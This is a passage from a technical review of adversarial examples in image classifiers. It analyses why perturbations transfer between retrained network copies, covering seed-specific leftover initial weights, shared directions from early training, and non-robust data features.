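At the largest budget, the remainder fooled unseen copies on two images in five. A component is therefore seed-specific only up to some size.

### Where the model's assumptions fail

In the model, the perturbation from attacking the average of nine networks equals the average of the perturbations from attacking each network separately. He and colleagues justify this by claiming that the cross-entropy of an average prediction equals the average of the individual cross-entropies, which is not true in general. If two networks assign probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 to the correct label, the loss of their average prediction is 0.69, but the average of their losses is 2.31.

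Attacks that follow the sign of the gradient also do not fit the additive model, because the signs of $s + r_i$ are not the signs of $s$ plus the signs of $r_i$. For a one-step attack, if the entries of two gradients follow bell curves and have correlation $c$, their signs have correlation $(2/\pi)\arcsin c$. A cosine of 0.281 between two sign vectors would then correspond to 0.43 between the gradients, and $\rho$ would be about 0.25 instead of 0.135. Repeating the step ten times makes the relation harder to work out, since a small difference early on changes every later gradient. The value of 0.135 therefore describes finished perturbations, and the copies' gradients may well have more in common.

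The $r_i$ may also vary in fewer dimensions than the model assumes. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) describes how to use a network's structure at a given input to compute a small subspace that should contain its adversarial perturbations. Removing that subspace from the perturbations cut their success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing a random subspace of the same dimension cut it only to 25.42%. If the seed-specific components of all copies lay in one common subspace of, say, 25 dimensions, the cosine between two of them would still average zero, but its standard deviation would be $1/\sqrt{25} = 0.2$. $\rho$ would then describe the average over many images, but the value for any single image could differ widely from it.

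### The part that depends on the architecture

Retrained copies share both their data and their architecture, and He and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the two. They first attacked the average of four copies of one architecture. Starting from that perturbation, they attacked copies of three other architectures, averaged the resulting perturbations, and called the average the data-dependent component. They then projected the original perturbation onto this component and called the remainder architecture-dependent. The table gives fooling rates on newly trained networks.

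| Source architecture | Architecture part, same architecture | Architecture part, other architectures | Data part, same architecture | Data part, other architectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 36.9% | 30.3% | 54.8% | 60.8% |
| DenseNet121 | 43.1% | 26.0% | 57.2% | 55.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 44.8% | 26.2% | 59.5% | 58.3% |
| SENet18 | 38.6% | 29.8% | 54.8% | 63.8% |

The architecture part worked better on its own architecture than on the others in all four cases, but for ResNet18 and SENet18 the advantage was less than ten percentage points. SENet18 adds a small module to the ResNet design, so counting the two as different architectures probably narrows the gap.

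The architecture part is also still partly seed-specific. It fooled the four copies used to compute it on 47% to 58% of images, which is 8 to 16 percentage points higher than its rate on new copies of the same architecture. Four copies are evidently too few to average out their differences.

Later work supports the idea that architecture contributes to the shared part. In *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), perturbations learned against one network transferred much better within the ResNet family than across architectures. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that an adversarial similarity score was near zero for pairs that included an ordinary classifier, but consistently positive for pairs of adversarially trained classifiers, even when their architectures differed. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST copies, by contrast, had less in common after adversarial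 training. The shared fraction $\rho$ evidently depends on how the networks were trained, and the estimate of 0.135 comes from one architecture and one short training run.

### Perturbations that fool only one copy

He and colleagues removed the shared direction after the attack had finished. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, avoided it at every step and obtained perturbations that hardly transfer at all. He trained a ResNet18 $f$ on CIFAR-10 as the network to fool, and ten more, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, from new initial weights. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$ and a chosen wrong label $y'$, his attack minimises

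$$L(f, x, y') + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y) .$$

The first term pushes $f$ towards the wrong label, and the sum keeps the ten other networks at the correct one. Nakkiran then tested the perturbed images on a newly trained ResNet18 that was not used in the attack, and counted a transfer only if this network gave the same wrong label.

| Budget | Attack | Success on $f$ | Transfer to a new copy |
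|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$, 8/255 | Ordinary projected gradient descent | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| $L_\infty$, 8/255 | Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| $L_2$, 2.5 | Ordinary projected gradient descent | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| $L_2$, 2.5 | Nakkiran's attack | 99.3% | 1.7% |

The networks that Khan and colleagues avoided fooling were all ones the attacker had access to. Nakkiran's perturbations also fail to fool a network that the attacker had no access to, as one would expect if the ten copies are enough to identify most of what all copies share. The seed-specific component alone also fools the source network almost every time.

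Nakkiran's transfer rates are much lower than the 20.3% of He and colleagues, but the two are not directly comparable. A new copy that gave a third label would count as fooled for He and colleagues but not for Nakkiran. His attack also pushes the other copies towards the correct answer, rather than only leaving out the shared direction. Because the attack searches for perturbations that do not transfer, its success does not measure how large the seed-specific component of an ordinary perturbation is.

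Nakkiran also tested whether a new network could learn anything useful from these perturbations. He perturbed each training image towards the next class in the list, labelled it as that class, and trained a network on the result. With ordinary $L_\infty$ perturbations, the new network classified 23.7% of normal test images correctly, even though all its training labels had looked wrong to a person. With the non-transferring perturbations, it classified only 2.5% correctly and labelled 75.9% as the next class, because it had learned from the visible content of the images rather than from the perturbations. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), which Nakkiran was responding to, attributes transfer to patterns in the data that many networks learn, and the non-transferring perturbations seem to contain few of these patterns.

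Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, used Nakkiran's method to make adversarial images that don't transfer, and found them fragile. They applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used to train the network. The attacked network still gave the attacker's label to 95.1% of the ordinary adversarial images, but to only 3.9% of the non-transferring ones, and 85.7% of the non-transferring ones went back to their original label. The blind spots of a single copy are apparently narrow enough that a slight shift or rotation moves most images out of them.

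Crawford and colleagues also measured how common seed-specific perturbations are among the results of an ordinary attack. For each attacked network, they trained four copies from other seeds and compared the copies' average output before and after the perturbation. They divided the change by the typical difference in output between unperturbed images of the two classes involved. A score near 0 means that the perturbation barely changes the other copies' output, and a score of 1 means that it changes their output as much as a real change of class would. On CIFAR-10, a sizeable share of the successful perturbations scored near 0 at small budgets. Above a certain budget, most perturbations strongly affected the other copies too.

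Crawford and colleagues conclude that the attack switches to features of the data once the budget is large enough. But their score would also rise if a perturbation kept the same direction and only grew longer, because a larger step along the same small shared component would change the other copies' outputs more. Distinguishing between these explanations would require measuring the shared fraction $\rho$ at each budget.

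### How many adversarial directions two models share

So far we have assumed that each copy has one adversarial direction per image, but an attacker can usually choose among many. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues counted how many mutually perpendicular perturbations of an image fool one network, and how many of those also fool another.

They first derived an upper limit for a linear loss. Suppose that a step along the gradient $g$ with the full $L_2$ budget has more effect than it needs, so that a fraction $\alpha$ of that effect would be enough to change the label. Any direction whose cosine with $g$ is at least $\alpha$ then works. The squared cosines between $g$ and a set of perpendicular directions cannot add up to more than one, so the number of working directions is at most

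$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{1}{\alpha^2} \right\rfloor ,$$

or the number of input dimensions if that is smaller. Tramèr and colleagues also showed how to construct a set of directions that reaches this limit. If the budget is five times the distance to the boundary, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and there are 25 such directions. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) extends the construction to $L_\infty$ budgets, where $k$ perpendicular sign patterns can each keep a share $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the effect of the full signed step.

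Tramèr and colleagues tested a pair of fully connected MNIST networks and found an average of 44.28 perpendicular perturbations that fooled the source network, of which 24.87 also fooled the target. For a pair of convolutional networks, the averages were 15.18 and 2.24. They used a different method on DREBIN, a dataset for detecting Android malware, where each perturbation changed at most ten of a program's 1,000 features. They found 42 independent perturbations, of which 22 transferred.

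The source and target in both MNIST pairs had different architectures, so these counts may understate how many directions retrained copies share. The $L_2$ budget of 5 was also large, at about 0.18 per pixel on an MNIST digit, nearly twice the larger perturbation size that Szegedy and colleagues used.

Another of their measurements comes closer to comparing retrained copies. For fully connected MNIST networks of the same design, the source's boundary was an average distance of 1.64 away along the source's adversarial direction, and the target's boundary was an average of 0.32 from the source's along that direction. If the target's boundary was usually farther away, the linear approximation gives a cosine of about 0.84, far above the 0.135 estimated for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. The fraction of a perturbation that copies share may therefore vary greatly with the dataset and the type of network.

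Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, use the cosine between two networks' gradients as a proxy for the overlap of their adversarial subspaces. When they trained the five members of a CIFAR-10 ensemble to have less aligned gradients, they found fewer mutually perpendicular directions that fooled the ensemble.

However, the overlap shrinks much more slowly than the cosine. Suppose that two networks have equally distant boundaries and linear losses, and that the angle between their gradients is $\varphi$. Applying the argument of Tramèr and colleagues to the direction halfway between the two gradients shows that the number of perpendicular directions that fool both networks can be as high as

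$$\frac{\cos^2(\varphi/2)}{\alpha^2} = \frac{1+\cos\varphi}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{\alpha^2} ,$$

rounded down. Even if the gradients are perpendicular, this is half the number that fool either network alone, provided that the budget is large enough for any direction to fool both. With a cosine of 0.135 it is 57%. Two copies can therefore share more than half of their adversarial directions, counted in this way, even though the single most damaging direction for one has little effect on the other.

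## Weights that training leaves at their random starting values

The clearest known source of seed-specific weakness is the weights that training never changes. Photographs vary along only some directions in input space. Weights that respond only to the other, off-data directions do not affect the training loss, so they keep their random initial values. An attacker can still move an image in an off-data direction, and each network then reacts according to its own random weights. Katzir and Elovici gave a similar explanation informally, and there is a proof for simple classifiers.

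### A linear classifier

Take a linear classifier that gives an input $x$ the score $w \cdot x$ and chooses the label +1 or −1 by the sign of the score. If the correct label is $y$, the usual losses have the form $\phi(y\,w \cdot x)$, and the gradient with respect to the weights is

$$\nabla_w L = y\,\phi'(y\,w \cdot x)\,x .$$

This is a multiple of $x$, so each step of gradient descent only adds multiples of training inputs to $w$. After $t$ steps

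$$w^t = w^0 + \sum_i c_i x_i$$

for some numbers $c_i$. If a direction $v$ is perpendicular to every training input, then $v \cdot w^t = v \cdot w^0$. This holds for any number of steps and any order of the data. It fails with weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step. It can also fail with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each entry of the gradient separately.

*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2019) uses weights that training leaves unchanged to prove that ordinary training can produce an accurate classifier that is very easy to fool. In its model, the inputs have $d$ coordinates, of which $\ell$ are zero in every example. In the other coordinates, the two classes have Gaussian distributions centred on $w^*$ and $-w^*$. Any classifier with weights $w^*$ on those coordinates is as accurate as possible, whatever its other $\ell$ weights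 are. These classifiers all have the same training loss, so the initialisation determines which one training reaches.

The theorem applies to gradient descent from random initial weights of typical size $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. With high probability, the resulting classifier is as accurate as possible on ordinary inputs, but a perturbation with an $L_\infty$ size of

$$\epsilon = \frac{2\|w^*\|^2}{\sqrt{\ell}}$$

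fools it on at least 95% of them. The perturbation changes only the coordinates that are always zero in the data, so it does not affect the correct answer.

The absolute values of the $\ell$ leftover weights add up to about $\sqrt{\ell}$, so moving each of these coordinates by $\epsilon$ against the sign of its weight lowers the score by $\epsilon\sqrt{\ell} = 2\|w^*\|^2$, twice the average score of an input from the positive class. If $\|w^*\| = 2$ and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, these scores average 4 with a standard deviation of 2, and the perturbation lowers them by 8. It flips every score between 0 and 8, the range within two standard deviations of the average, which covers 95% of these inputs. With 2,856 unused coordinates, $\epsilon$ is only 0.15, much smaller than the noise in the coordinates that the data use.

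### Two copies of a linear classifier

Suggala and colleagues consider one classifier at a time, but the consequence for two seeds follows directly. Suppose that images with 3,072 values vary in only 216 dimensions, which leaves 2,856 off-data dimensions. Two linear classifiers trained from seeds A and B have the weights

$$w_A = s + r_A , \qquad w_B = s + r_B ,$$

where $s$ is the part that training has determined and $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the leftovers. The two copies have the same $s$ if both have converged to the same solution within the span of the data. The leftovers are independent random vectors in 2,856 dimensions, so the cosine between them averages zero, with a standard deviation of

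$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2856}} \approx 0.019 .$$

A step along $r_A$ that lowers A's score by 1 therefore typically changes B's score by about 0.02, and is as likely to raise it as to lower it. If the step lowers B's score, an attacker would need to make it about 50 times as long to lower that score by 1. A step along $s$ changes both scores equally.

This is the additive model from the previous section, with a known cause for each component. For a linear classifier, the gradient of the score with respect to the input is the weight vector itself, so the cosine between the two copies' adversarial directions is close to

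$$\rho = \frac{\|s\|^2}{\|s\|^2 + \|r\|^2} .$$

The leftover would have to be about 2.5 times as long as the trained part to give the value of 0.135 estimated from He and colleagues' results. This is plausible for a linear classifier. If each initial weight is drawn with a variance of $1/d$, a common choice, the leftover has length 0.96, and the trained part would need a length of 0.38. But He and colleagues used deep convolutional networks, so getting the same value for a linear classifier does not show that leftover weights caused their result.

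### Networks before training

An untrained linear classifier with random weights already has adversarial examples. Its score on an input $x$ is typically about $\|w\|\,\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to $x$. The distance from $x$ to the decision boundary is the score divided by $\|w\|$, or about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$. For a CIFAR-10 image, this is under 2% of $\|x\|$.

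Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved that the same is true of untrained networks with several layers. In a ReLU network, each hidden unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. They showed that, for any fixed input and most random weights, there is a step along the gradient that changes the sign of the output and whose length relative to the input is at most

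$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{d}} ,$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure and $c$ depends on the number of layers. The result holds for a wide range of layer widths. Earlier proofs had covered only two-layer networks and networks whose layers narrow quickly.

Random networks have adversarial examples because they are almost linear near any given input. Bartlett and colleagues proved this near-linearity by showing that the gradient hardly changes within a fairly large ball around the input. The result requires the number of layers to stay fixed as the network gets wider, since a very deep random network computes a nearly constant function and has no adversarial examples.

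Two untrained copies of a network have unrelated random weights, and training then adds a part that they share. The question is how much of the random part survives. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks, like untrained ones, stay nearly linear and are vulnerable to adversarial examples for that reason.

### Two-layer networks after training

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that the random part survives in a simple trained network. The network has $m$ hidden units and computes

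$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \max(0,\, w_i \cdot x) .$$

Each entry of $w_i$ starts as a random number with variance $1/d$. The output weights $u_i$ are $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$ with random signs, and training does not change them. All the training data lie in a linear subspace of dimension $d - \ell$.

If unit $i$ is active on a training image, the gradient with respect to $w_i$ is a multiple of that image, and if the unit is inactive, the gradient is zero. The argument for the linear classifier therefore applies to each hidden unit separately, and training does not change $\hat w_i$, the part of $w_i$ perpendicular to the data.

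At an image $x_0$ in the data subspace, the off-data part of the gradient with respect to the input is the sum of $u_i \hat w_i$ over the active units. The vectors $\hat w_i$ have had no effect on training or on which units are active at $x_0$, so they are still independent random vectors. If $k$ of the $m$ units are active, the squared length of the sum is about $k\ell/(md)$. The first theorem of Melamed and colleagues is that the length is at least

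$$\sqrt{\frac{k\ell}{2md}}$$

with a probability of at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$. With the dimensions of the earlier example and half the units active, the guaranteed length is 0.48 and the typical length is 0.68. To first order, an image with a score of 1 is then about 1.5 away from the decision boundary in an off-data direction.

The argument by Melamed and colleagues implies that the off-data gradients of two copies are unrelated, although their paper does not compare two networks. If we hold fixed everything that training has determined in both networks, the two gradients are sums of independent random vectors in the same 2,856 dimensions. Their cosine is therefore typically about 0.02, as in the linear case, even if the copies give identical outputs on every image in the data subspace.

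Off-data gradients at two different images are much more similar within one copy than between copies. If half the units are active at each image and the two sets of active units are unrelated, a quarter of all units are active at both, and the cosine between the copy's two off-data gradients is about 0.5. A copy's off-data weakness is therefore largely the same from one image to the next, but almost completely different from another copy's.

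### One direction that flips every image

A large gradient does not guarantee an adversarial example, because hidden units can switch on or off along the way. The second main theorem of Melamed and colleagues deals with this by constructing a perturbation directly from the leftover weights. For an image with a positive score, it is

$$z = \alpha\Big(\sum_{u_i<0} \hat w_i - \sum_{u_i>0} \hat w_i\Big) ,$$

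and for an image with a negative score the sign is reversed. The perturbation raises the inputs of units that count against the current label and lowers the inputs of units that count for it. Each unit responds to its own leftover vector by about $\ell/d$, while the leftovers of all the other units together add random noise of about $\sqrt{\ell m}/d$. The intended effect therefore dominates if $\ell$ is much larger than $m$.

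Only the sign and the length $\alpha$ depend on the image, so a single direction can flip the label of any image in the data subspace, though images with higher scores need a longer step. A second copy's direction is built from its own initial weights and, as before, is almost perpendicular to the first. A perturbation that flips every image on one copy should therefore have very little effect on the other. This is again an inference, since Melamed and colleagues did not test transfer.

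The theorem requires $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$. With $d = 3{,}072$ input dimensions and $\ell = 2{,}856$ off-data dimensions, it covers networks with at most $m = 8$ hidden units. Its bound on the perturbation size is also loose. If two of the eight units are active and count against the current label, the bound is about 47 times the score, compared with 1.5 times in the first-order estimate. Melamed and colleagues describe the width condition as a limitation of their proof technique, and the lower bound on the gradient does not need it. Wider networks may have the same weakness, but the theorem does not prove it.

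They also argue that the perturbation is small compared with the image. Training slows sharply as scores rise, so the images closest to the boundary should have scores of at most about $\log^2 d$, while an image with values of about 1 has length $\sqrt{d}$. This comparison only works in very high dimensions. For CIFAR-10, $\log^2 d$ is about 64 and $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55.

### Smaller initial weights and weight decay

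If leftover weights cause the weakness, starting with smaller weights should reduce it. Melamed and colleagues proved that if the initial weights have standard deviation $\beta$, the off-data gradient is at most

$$\beta\sqrt{\frac{2k\ell}{m}}$$

with high probability, so dividing the initial weights by three divides this bound by three. To guarantee that an off-data perturbation has to be about as long as the image itself, they set $\beta$ to $1/(d\sqrt{2})$. For a CIFAR-10 image, this is 78 times smaller than the standard choice.

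Weight decay has the same effect more gradually. With step size $\eta$ and decay strength $\lambda$, it is the only thing that acts on the leftover weights, and after $T$ steps

$$\hat w_i^{(T)} = (1-\eta\lambda)^T\, \hat w_i^{(0)} .$$

Typical values for CIFAR-10 are a step size of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.0005. One hundred passes through the data in batches of 128 take about 39,000 steps, which would shrink the leftover weights to 14% of their initial size. Ten passes, the length of He and colleagues' training runs, would shrink them only to 82%. The step size usually falls during training, so the weights would shrink more slowly than this.

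Smaller leftovers should also make the copies more alike. In the linear example with a cosine of 0.135, halving the leftovers would raise the cosine to 0.38, and reducing them to a tenth would raise it to 0.94, if the trained part stayed the same. Perturbations should then transfer better between copies, even though each copy would be harder to fool. Melamed and colleagues did not train pairs of copies to test this.

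Their experiments measured the effect on single networks. In the simplest, they placed seven training points on a line in a plane and trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden units. The decision boundary ran close to the line, so a small step off the line changed the predicted label. When they divided the initial weights by three or added weight decay, the boundary moved much further from the line. A five-layer network behaved the same way. They trained every layer of both networks, a case the theorems do not cover.

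They also trained a three-layer network on MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions. They divided the first layer's initial weights by different factors, then attacked 200 random points within the data subspace, only in off-data directions, or without restriction. With smaller initial weights, the off-data and unrestricted attacks needed larger perturbations, but attacks within the data subspace were almost unaffected. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because shrinking the weights mattered only in the directions where leftover weights should matter. But the projection forced the digits into an exact subspace, whereas unmodified digits need 153 dimensions to capture even 95% of their variance.

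The scale of the initial weights matters in other settings too. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) varied it in graph neural networks trained on Cora and CiteSeer, two collections of linked scientific papers. At some attack budgets, the choice of initial weights made a difference of 5% to 15%. *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (Dohmatob and Bietti, 2022) studied "lazy" training, in which the weights stay so close to their starting values that the network behaves like a linear model around them. It found that badly scaled initial weights can make such networks less robust. Neither result shows that networks initialized at the same scale from different seeds have different weaknesses.

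### Real images and convolutional networks

Real photographs lie only approximately in a linear subspace. Melamed and colleagues found that 98 dimensions capture 90% of the variance of CIFAR-10 and 216 capture 95%. The remaining 2,856 dimensions contain the other 5%, so training does change the weights that respond to them.

However, it changes them slowly. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, analysed this for linear classifiers and two-layer linear networks. The loss curves more steeply along directions in which the data vary more, and the steepest of these limits the step size, because larger steps would overshoot. The same step size is far too small for directions with little variance. If the variances along the two kinds of direction are $\sigma_\parallel^2$ and $\sigma_\perp^2$, learning the low-variance weights takes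 longer by a factor of about

$$\frac{\sigma_\parallel^2}{\sigma_\perp^2} .$$

For CIFAR-10, the average variance per dimension is $0.95/216$ in the first 216 dimensions and $0.05/2856$ in the rest, a ratio of about 250. If training had closed 99% of the gap between the initial and best weights in a higher-variance direction, it would have closed only about 2% of the gap in a lower-variance direction. The weights there would be nearly as random and seed-specific as if the data did not vary in that direction at all. This is a rough calculation for a linear model, and it ignores the wide differences in variance within each group.

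Convolutional networks fit the theory less well. The first layer of a ResNet18 for CIFAR-10 applies the same filters everywhere in the image, and each filter covers a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, or 27 numbers. Patches from 50,000 photographs vary in all 27 dimensions, so no part of a filter is completely untrained. Later layers could still retain some of their random starting weights. In any fully connected layer, the gradient for each unit's weights on a training example is a multiple of the layer's input, so the weights keep their initial values in every direction orthogonal to all the inputs the layer receives during training. But the inputs to a later layer change as the earlier layers learn, so it is hard to say how many such directions remain. Melamed and colleagues leave both deeper networks and convolutions as open problems.

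### Very long training

If slow learning is responsible, networks should become more robust when training continues long after they have stopped improving on ordinary images. Haldar, Xing and colleagues tested this with convolutional networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. The training loss was close to zero after about ten passes through the data, but they continued training to 1,000 passes. Accuracy on unperturbed images stayed about the same, while accuracy under projected gradient descent attacks kept rising. It rose faster with a second-order optimiser, which adjusts the step size to the curvature in each direction.

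With that optimiser, accuracy under attack reached about 80% on MNIST with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3, compared with the 3.5% that Mądry and colleagues had found for an ordinarily trained network. On CIFAR-10, 4,000 passes with a standard optimiser gave about 60% with a budget of 8/255. Haldar, Xing and colleagues compare this with 47% for an adversarially trained network.

These results are doubtful, since it would be remarkable if ordinary training beat training on attacked images. After thousands of passes through the training data, the probability a network assigns to the correct label can be so close to 1 that it rounds to exactly 1. The computed gradient is then zero, so projected gradient descent has no direction to follow, even if adversarial images are close by. Haldar, Xing and colleagues used no other kind of attack, so their experiment cannot distinguish a robust network from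 one on which this attack fails.

They also found no improvement in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using averages over each batch. Many of the experiments on retrained copies used ResNet18, which has batch normalisation in its standard form. Long training may therefore not remove the seed-specific weaknesses of these networks, even if it removes those of simpler ones.

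### Off-data weaknesses that come from the data

A second objection is that leftover weights may not be the main reason that off-data perturbations work. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, point out that the effect described by Melamed and colleagues disappears if training continues forever, because the trained part of the weights grows without limit while the leftover part stays the same size. They conclude that the leftover part contributes in practice but is not the main cause.

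The first part of this argument is correct, but the limit may be irrelevant to real networks. The gradient of the loss shrinks exponentially as the scores rise, so each increase in the trained weights takes many more steps than the last. A network trained for only 100 or 200 passes through the data can still be far from the point where its leftover weights become negligible.

Haldar, Xing and Song propose a different cause. In their model, the images form clusters, and each cluster is shifted slightly in a random off-data direction. These shifts help to predict the label, so a network learns to use them. An attacker can then imitate the shift of another class. In their theorem, the attack direction is the sum of the clusters' off-data shifts, each with the sign of its cluster's label.

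This direction depends only on the data, so every retrained copy should have it. Off-data perturbations should therefore mostly succeed on other copies if they exploit shifts in the data, and mostly fail if they exploit leftover weights. Both explanations can be true of the same network, and comparing off-data gradients across seeds would show how much each contributes. Haldar, Xing and Song trained up to 30 copies of a network in some experiments, but only to average their accuracy.

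Their simulations favour their explanation. Smaller initial weights and weight decay made the networks only slightly more robust and left them about as vulnerable to off-data attacks. But the simulated data contained the shifts that the theory assumes, so the simulations show what happens if real data have such shifts without testing whether they do.

One of their experiments on real images fits the leftover-weights explanation better. They trained a convolutional network on MNIST digits with a grey border added, which in one case increased the number of pixels from 784 to 1,156. The wider the border, the smaller the $L_2$ perturbation needed to fool the network, until that size levelled off. Every border pixel had the same value in every image, so the border contained no shifts for the network to learn, but it added off-data directions in which weights could keep their initial values.

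They also trained ResNet18 to tell dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs at three resolutions. The networks became more vulnerable to $L_\infty$ attacks as the resolution rose from 64 to 320 pixels per side, although estimates of how many dimensions the images vary in hardly changed. This result is harder to interpret, because the same $L_\infty$ budget allows a longer perturbation when there are more pixels. A higher resolution would also help an attacker under either theory.

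## Why copies also share adversarial directions

Weights left over from initialization explain why copies of a network differ, but not why their adversarial directions are closer together than chance. In He and colleagues' ResNet18 networks, the perturbation for one copy was about 74° from the perturbation for nine other copies, whereas unrelated directions would be about 90° apart. The copies start with unrelated weights, so training must give them something in common.

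### The first training steps

BenShmuel measured the angle between two copies' adversarial directions after each training step. The copies were fully connected networks learning to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. They trained on different batches of 128 images, using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.01. Before training, the angle averaged close to 90° over 100 test images. After one step it was under 40°, although both networks still had 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. Their accuracies did not start rising until steps 3 and 10. The angle also fell early in training between copies of convolutional networks, including a VGG11 that learned to tell goldfish from white sharks in ImageNet.

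BenShmuel's explanation starts with the first layer. Each hidden unit there has one weight per pixel value, so its weights form a vector in input space. After a single training step on 30 images, the updates to two such vectors were on average 73° to 75° apart within one network and 74° to 76° apart between two networks, compared with about 89° expected by chance. The updates were therefore almost as similar between copies as within one copy.

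The form of the gradient partly explains this correlation, which BenShmuel calls unexpected. The update to a first-layer unit is a weighted sum of the images in the batch, as it is for the linear classifier in the previous section. Photographs share many coarse features, such as large areas that are lighter or darker than average, so different weighted sums of them are likely to be correlated.

The updates then carry over to the adversarial direction, because the gradient of the output with respect to the input is a weighted sum of the first-layer vectors:

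$$\nabla_x f = \sum_j a_j w_j ,$$

where $a_j$ is the influence of unit $j$ on the output. If the updates are large enough to swamp the initial weights, two copies with correlated updates will have correlated adversarial directions.

A rough calculation, which is not in BenShmuel's paper, shows that the updates need not be larger than the initial weights. The update to $w_j$ has a sign that depends on $a_j$, so the updates of different units reinforce each other in the sum, while the random initial weights mostly cancel. Suppose that there are $k$ units of equal influence, that the initial weights have typical size $\sigma$, and that each weight moves by $\eta$ along a shared direction. The updates then outweigh the initial weights by a factor of about

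$$\frac{\eta k}{\sigma\sqrt{k}} = \frac{\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt{k} .$$

With 1,000 units, a typical initial weight of 0.018 and a step of 0.01, this factor is about 18. The true factor would be smaller because the measured updates are only partly aligned.

The optimiser matters because it sets the size of the step. Stochastic gradient descent moves each weight by the learning rate $\eta$ times its gradient $g$, which is usually much smaller than 1. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. At the first step, these averages contain only one gradient, so the change is

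$$-\eta\,\frac{g}{\sqrt{g^2}} = -\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g) .$$

Every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by the full learning rate, however small the gradient. BenShmuel found the same early alignment with stochastic gradient descent, but it was weaker and required a higher learning rate.

An angle below 40° does not prove that perturbations transfer this early, because BenShmuel subtracted every angle above 90° from 180°, which makes exactly opposite directions count as perfectly aligned. Two copies could easily have opposite directions after one step. If the cats happen to be brighter than the dogs in one copy's batch and darker in the other's, one network will treat brightness as evidence for cats and the other as evidence for dogs. A perturbation that raises the first network's loss would then lower the second's. Using only two classes probably also makes the angles smaller, because there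 is only one wrong label to move towards.

BenShmuel suggests that early alignment has a lasting effect, because a large first step can bring both copies close to the same solution. Pairs of convolutional networks learned to tell airplanes from automobiles at a learning rate of either 0.01 or 0.0001. After convergence, accuracy was about the same at both rates, but the angle between the two copies' adversarial directions was very different. However, the learning rate differed throughout training, so the first steps may not be responsible. A better test would use a high rate for only the first few steps and the same lower rate afterwards.

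In Ravikumar and colleagues' experiments, switching to Adam made adversarial examples transfer better between ResNet18 copies but considerably worse between VGG11 copies, so Adam does not always make trained copies more alike. BenShmuel's claim about later training needs independent confirmation because it comes from a single-author preprint.

### Predictive but brittle patterns in the data

Copies also train on the same data, and in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that adversarial perturbations exploit real patterns in those data. They define a feature as any function $g(x)$ of the image, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. For two classes with labels $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it is correlated with the label, so that $\mathbb{E}[y\,g(x)] > 0$. It is robust if it remains useful when an attacker chooses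 the worst perturbation of each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y\,g(x+\delta)\Big] > 0 .$$

Ordinary training makes no distinction between robust and non-robust features, since both reduce the loss.

Suppose an input has two independent coordinates. The first averages $+1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages only $\pm 0.1$, but its standard deviation is 0.05, which makes it the better predictor. The most accurate linear classifier weights each coordinate by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40. A typical positive input has a score of $1 + 4 = 5$, and lowering its second coordinate by 0.2 reduces the score to $-3$. Every copy that learns this classifier has this weakness, whatever its initial weights.

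Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features exist in photographs. They perturbed each training image towards a target class and labelled it as that class, as Nakkiran later did. They chose the target at random in one version and assigned each original class a fixed target in the other. They then trained new networks on the relabelled images and tested them on unmodified photographs.

| Training set | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, reduced version of ImageNet |
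|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The results with fixed targets are more convincing than those with random targets. With random targets, the perturbations might add very weak robust features of the new class to an image, and a follow-up analysis found that these account for a small amount of accuracy. With fixed targets, the visible content of each image is consistently paired with the wrong label, so a network that relied on it would do worse than chance on normal photographs.

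The experiment also helps separate the shared component of a perturbation from the seed-specific one. The new network's accuracy on normal photographs must come from patterns that real images of the class also contain. The network could also learn the attacked network's peculiarities, since they too predict the labels in the relabelled set, but normal photographs would not contain them in any useful form. Nakkiran's non-transferring perturbations, which taught a new network almost nothing useful, fit this explanation.

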